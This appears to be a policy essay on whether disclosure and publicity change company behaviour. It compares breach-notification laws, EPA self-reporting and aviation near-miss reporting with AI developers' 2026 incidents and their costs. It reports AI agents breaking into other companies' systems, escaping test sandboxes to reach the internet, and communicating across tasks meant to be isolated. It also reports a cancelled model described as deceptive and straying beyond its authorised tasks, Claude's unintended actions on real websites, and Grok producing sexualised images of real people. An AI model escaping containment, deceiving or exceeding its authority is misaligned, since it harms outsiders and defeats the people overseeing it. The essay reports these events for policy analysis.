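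AI developers' incident reports are scattered across blog posts, technical reports and documents released with new models. A regulator might therefore have some effect just by collecting them in one place, in a standard form and under each developer's name.

### Letters to the victims of data breaches

Between 2003 and 2009, 45 US states began requiring companies to notify people whose personal information they had lost. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in identity theft complaints in states that had such a law with changes in states that did not yet have one, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent.

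That estimate is uncertain. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early version of the study, using data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2 per cent. A late draft by Romanosky and colleagues estimated 5.7 per cent, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 per cent. The data also come from victims' complaints, which may increase when a law makes people more aware of identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and got similar results.

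A bigger problem is that the study did not observe companies' behaviour. Identity theft could have fallen because companies protected data better, or because people who received a letter cancelled their cards. The draft found some evidence of an effect about a year after a law took effect, but none after 18 months. Better security would probably last longer, whereas people soon stop paying attention to letters. In one survey the draft cites, 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored letters about breaches. Stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue, were no more effective than weaker ones.

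Telang later tested whether customers punish a company that has had a breach. In 2014, the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had been stealing card details from Home Depot, an American home improvement chain. The company later counted 56 million stolen card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit card sales at 302 of its stores for the 20 weeks around the news. They reasoned that angry customers could leave more easily if Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, had a branch within three miles. They found no sign that the 188 stores with a Lowe's nearby lost business compared with the other 114.

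Hydari and colleagues suggest that breach notification laws may therefore be ineffective, because the laws rely on companies fearing the loss of customers. This goes further than their evidence. Their figures rule out a relative fall of more than about 5 per cent in customer visits, but sales could have fallen by 15 per cent without the study detecting it. The method would also miss any loss of customers that affected all Home Depot stores equally. Even so, the company seems not to have expected customers to leave, since it warned investors about lawsuits and the cost of repairs but not about lost sales.

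### Self-reporting when regulators are watching

The companies discussed so far had little choice about disclosure, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also has a voluntary scheme. Its Audit Policy is a safe harbour for companies that report and fix their own violations.

Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the scheme if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's theory.

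In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied whether industrial facilities that promised to police themselves did so, using data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities with poor past records, which had the most to improve, were less likely to keep them.

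Facilities were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat of punishment, which complicates the case for penalties. Short and Toffel think such threats can weaken a company's own motivation to do the right thing. A company might also make a promise just to end a confrontation and then forget about it. Frequent inspections seem to work better than a single threat.

The main weakness of both studies is that regulators choose whom to inspect. An inspected facility might report more because it has more violations, or because the inspector pointed out a problem it had missed. Short and Toffel controlled for facilities' past records and other characteristics, but their comparison was less like a random experiment than the one OSHA's threshold allowed.

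This suggests that OpenAI would be more likely to follow its September reporting rules if an outsider regularly checked its records. It also suggests caution about promises that companies make under political pressure after an embarrassing failure, as several did in 2026.

### Why aviation keeps near misses confidential

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

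The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has run the system since 1976.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA. NASA's staff may call for more details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the pilot as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

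The immunity applies only if the pilot files within ten days, did not break the rules deliberately, and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes.

This exchange works because each side has something to offer. Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can threaten their licences and has a reasonable chance of finding out about their mistakes. Pilots can explain why a mistake happened, which radar cannot show. They also have an unusually strong personal interest in preventing crashes.

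An American AI developer has less reason to accept such an offer because it faces few penalties that a regulator could waive. A safe harbour may therefore do little good until developers face a credible penalty for staying silent.

In exchange for candid reports, the FAA gives up the power to fine pilots for honest mistakes they have reported. NASA publishes the reports anonymised, so other crews can learn from them, but passengers cannot use them to choose a safer airline. The reports also don't show how common a problem is, because filing is voluntary and a rise may only mean that more people are reporting.

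Offering leniency in exchange for disclosure is riskier when the reporter is a company, and the regulator still has to check that the company fixes the problem. Under a separate programme, the FAA generally does not fine airlines that disclose their own violations and correct them. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the local FAA office had become too close to Southwest and had not made sure the airline fixed the problems it disclosed. Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

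When a plane crashes, however, the agency that investigates publishes its findings, including the airline's name. AI regulators could divide cases similarly. A developer whose monitor stops an agent just before it leaves a test environment could report that in confidence. If the agent gets out and breaks into another company's systems, the public would get a full account.

### When publicity changes conduct

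The studies suggest that publicity works best when someone other than the company has established the facts, readers can compare companies, and people who see the information can act on it.

| Publicity | Who established the facts | Could readers compare companies? | Who could act | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Partly, from the fines and violations listed | Workers, mainly where unions were strong, and some customers | Far fewer violations nearby, but no effect where unions were weak |
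| Mine safety records | Mostly government inspectors | Yes | Investors and senior managers | 11 per cent fewer violations and 13 per cent fewer injuries |
| Letters about data breaches | Usually the company | Not easily | People whose data the company had lost | About 6 per cent less identity theft, for unclear reasons |
| Home Depot's breach | A journalist, then the company | No | Customers, especially with a rival nearby | No detectable loss of business |

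Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. The evidence is strongest for the condition that the audience can act, because Johnson could compare the same kind of press release in places with strong and weak unions. The mine study is evidence that comparable information helps, since most of the facts were already public and the main change was in how they were presented. No study here compared the effects of an official finding and a company's own account of the same event.

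Publicity may sometimes change company behaviour without an official finding. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report how much toxic material they release, using their own figures. Romanosky and colleagues cite Konar and Cohen (1997), who found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures came out later reduced their emissions the most. Because those companies were legally required to report and used standard categories, investors could compare them even though no inspector had checked each figure.

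Home Depot fits less well because its customers knew about the breach and many had another store nearby, but they apparently kept shopping there. They may have cared little because banks usually refund fraudulent card payments. An audience also needs a reason to act, and an AI developer's customers may not have one if its agent harmed only strangers.

Comparable figures can also be distorted. Jin and Leslie (2003), whose work Christensen and colleagues discuss, studied a rule that made restaurants display hygiene grades. Hygiene improved and food poisoning fell, but inspectors also became more likely to give scores just high enough for a better grade. If a law required AI developers to publish their yearly number of serious incidents, their staff would face similar pressure to classify borderline cases as minor.

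Most AI disclosures in 2026 met few of these conditions. Developers usually established the facts themselves, and each used its own definition of an incident. California's annual summaries will be based on reports required by law, but they will be anonymised, so customers will not be able to use them to choose between developers.

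## What incidents have cost AI companies

The incidents of 2026 are barely visible in the published figures of the companies responsible. Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached Hugging Face, the company had more demand than it could serve. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in the quarter when it disclosed its first four break-ins. The most visible costs came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own decisions to pause training, cancel a model and restrict tests, and from measures that governments imposed for other reasons.

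### Customers, revenue and valuation

In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some customers may have left over the breach, but a company that is turning people away can quickly replace them, so lost trust costs it little until it has capacity to spare.

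Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue between July and September, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing by the company's standards. Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, problems over data retention, strong competition from Astra and possibly a summer lull, but does not mention the incidents as a cause. OpenAI did better than Anthropic over the same months, even though its agents had caused the most serious known incident. One would expect the opposite if customers were punishing developers in proportion to the harm.

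Customers who wanted to punish a developer had few alternatives. By mid-August every major AI laboratory had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A buyer who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, for example, would still be using a developer that had reported one.

The incidents could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money. Its revenue in the previous quarter was about $11.6 billion. If bad publicity cut its growth from 46 to 45 per cent, it lost about $116 million in sales, more than a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of California's AI law. Nobody could detect a loss of that size in accounts that change so much for other reasons.

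Valuations have the same problem. Anthropic's last funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). On 6 September, five weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60 per cent chance that it would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Expectations had risen despite the incidents, but they might have risen further without them.

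### What event studies can measure

OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price when the incidents became public, which rules out an event study for either company. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but it is so large that the effect of a typical incident would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily changes in its share price.

Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion and its shares usually rise or fall by about 1 per cent a day, or $40 billion, for reasons unrelated to the wider market. If news of an incident costs the company $1 billion in lost trust, its shares fall by an extra 0.025 per cent. Averaging over many incidents reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so researchers would need about 6,400 separate incidents at companies like this one to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

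No single company has that many incidents on record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identified 9,001 incidents in three public databases between January 2016 and early September 2026, involving organisations of every kind. It compares 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had disclosed. The dataset records which organisation supplied or used each system, so one like it could support an event study of smaller listed companies, where an incident might visibly move the share price.

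*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes an event study of major AI model releases. It first estimates how strongly each company's shares respond to developments in AI, then compares the most and least responsive companies in the days around the releases, separating releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI from those by other developers. The results support the idea that share prices reflect economically important AI news. However, a release can change the prospects of whole industries, while an incident may affect only one developer, so the results are of little use for estimating what an incident would cost.

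Prediction markets could provide a rough substitute for a share price. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's expected value on these markets fell by about 4 per cent when its quarterly revenue came out. If traders expected a valuation of $2 trillion, that is $80 billion. Someone could make the same comparison for the days around Anthropic's October report on Claude's misuse of government websites. The estimate would be crude because these markets are small and other news arrives every day, but it would at least separate investors' reaction to the report from the growth of the business.

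### Staff, contracts and insurance

Several senior people had left OpenAI by mid-August. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios does not give their reasons, so the departures may have been unrelated to the breach. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work.

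If Freedman is right, employees may punish a company more than customers do for harming strangers. A safety researcher deals with the company, cares about the victims and is hard to replace. This gives the company a reason to take care even when its customers are indifferent, though a weaker one if the employees who care most have already left.

Anthropic's best-documented loss of business came from a dispute over military use of its models, which began months before the public learned of any break-in. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company insisted on restricting some lawful military uses of its models. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals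 panel upheld the label in September.

The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in June, citing cybersecurity concerns. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on its return two weeks later, with a new safeguard that made the model refuse some harmless requests. The government objected to the model's capabilities rather than to an incident, but the episode still shows developers how quickly officials can take a product off the market. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that there is definitely regulatory risk.

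Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. That warning is about a future disaster, so it does not show whether insurers raised Anthropic's premiums or refused to cover its agents after the summer's break-ins, which would be a much better measure of what the incidents cost.

### Pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time, computing power and one planned release. Most of this went into fixing the problems, so it doesn't count as a reputational penalty under the definition used for other industries.

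| Measure in 2026 | Date | Reason the company gave | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays" |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the live internet | About 11 days |
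| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | The model fell short of safety standards | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | October | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | No published figure |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, a significant continuing expense for a company that could not serve all its customers.

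Fear of regulation could explain part of this. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop tests like the one that led to the breach, but OpenAI had taken its first steps before their letter arrived. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Ignoring that finding could have invited a complaint like the one the Midas Project made in February, although any fine would have been far smaller than the cost of delaying a major model.

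OpenAI probably also cared about its reputation, since it was preparing to sell shares and trying to keep its researchers. It told Axios first that it was slowing Astra's release, which suggests that it wanted credit for its caution. But a company interested only in appearances could have announced a smaller measure. The best explanation for the size and detail of the August changes is that OpenAI was concerned about safety, and that the breach prompted it to act then.

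The September pause is clearer evidence of safety concern. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had assumed in its safety case that this could not happen. It stopped the run, then paused other training and testing until it had fixed the gap and attacked its own system to look for more. There was no sign of serious harm to an outsider, and announcing the pause was embarrassing because it was the company's second in three months.

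The pause also led to lasting changes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved training offline and used its strongest models to search for ways out. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use or public release. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

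OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Those faults would have harmed paying customers, because OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

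Reputation should work best in such a case, because the people at risk can switch to another company. OpenAI therefore had both a commercial and a safety reason to cancel the release, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic was more reluctant to pause. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 1 September it had temporarily paused some training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. In October it suspended live internet access for its evaluations and announced the change in the same report that disclosed the incidents, before the White House had publicly responded. Anthropic may have expected an angry response, but the suspension was also an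 obvious safety measure.

All these measures are harder to sustain if competitors do not adopt them. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and it now wants developers to agree on common limits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering document as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, so the length of a pause depends partly on how far ahead its rivals are.

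### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that these risks include an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, legal liability for what AI agents do, and models that had escaped testing. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its models increasingly write its code and do its research, so their misbehaviour could undermine the company's own safety work.

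Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Nolan called the risks perhaps the wildest that any company had disclosed before going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing contained little for anyone but investors, and proposed a second prospectus covering risks to the public.

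Chakravorti's objection follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which must cover what matters to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. The 20 visa applications that Claude sent mattered to the State Department, but they could hardly affect the value of a company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue. An incident matters to investors mainly if it brings lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. So the prospectus is useful for learning about investigations of Anthropic, but it is a poor substitute for the company's incident reports.

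Misleading investors is expensive. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although its staff had found a flaw that exposed users' data on the social network Google+. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

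Once its shares are listed, Anthropic will have to publish regular financial reports and promptly disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. Researchers will be able to use changes in its share price to estimate the cost of its next incident. Shareholders may sue if the price falls after Anthropic reveals something it had hidden. The risk of such lawsuits adds a penalty for concealing incidents large enough to matter to investors, while most voluntary disclosure has no such penalty.

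Going public could also make it harder for Anthropic to pause. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that investors would complain if OpenAI released a stronger product while Anthropic held back. Investors could not outvote Anthropic's founders, who will keep most of the control through a special share. But unhappy investors could sell, and the founders have reasons to care about the share price because they own a great deal of stock and the company pays its staff partly in shares.

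### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the new year, users asked it to undress people, including children, in photographs and shared the results. Researchers at AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of these were of people presenting as women.

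| Date in January 2026 | Regulators and governments | X and Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 5–11 January | Ireland's online safety regulator becomes involved | |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, opens a formal investigation; a nationwide restriction takes effect in Malaysia | X's safety account says the platform acts against illegal content |
| 14 January | The prime minister, Keir Starmer, tells Parliament that X is acting to comply with British law | X then announces a block on editing images of real people in revealing clothing |
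| 15 January | Ofcom welcomes the change but continues its investigation | |

A company's public tone is a poor guide to what it will do. OpenAI and Anthropic apologised, published reports or at least accepted that something had gone wrong. Musk instead dismissed the British government's moves as "any excuse for censorship" and posted an image of Starmer in a bikini, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. X still changed the product within about two days of Ofcom's announcement.

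Crowell & Moring notes that X's block covers all users, but only in places where such images are illegal. Customers elsewhere could be just as disgusted by the images, so if X had mainly wanted to win back trust, it would have had good reason to apply the block everywhere. The limit suggests that the law determined how far X went.

X also restricted creating and editing images through the Grok account to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. This change is harder to interpret, because it may have reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but it also let X charge for access to the tool.

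Publicity also mattered. British law had not stopped Grok from producing the images, and Ofcom (2026) opened its case in response to reports of them. Without the public outcry, regulators might have taken months to notice or act. The threat of legal action gave X a reason to change the product.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and it can ask a court to block a site in Britain. Fines can be much smaller. RPC mentions a recent £1 million fine against another company for failing to check users' ages. As with Cruise's permits, the risk of losing access to a market may have worried X more than the likely fine. Ofcom's next step was a provisional decision, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, so X changed Grok well before Ofcom could have penalised it.

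Grok posted the images in public, so X could not have kept the incident quiet. The Online Safety Act also already covered the images. Both facts made it much easier to act against X than against a developer whose agent misbehaves on a private server.

The public can read Musk's posts about censorship but not X's reply to Ofcom, the regulator that could fine the company. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for the reply, citing an exemption that does not require it to weigh the public interest.
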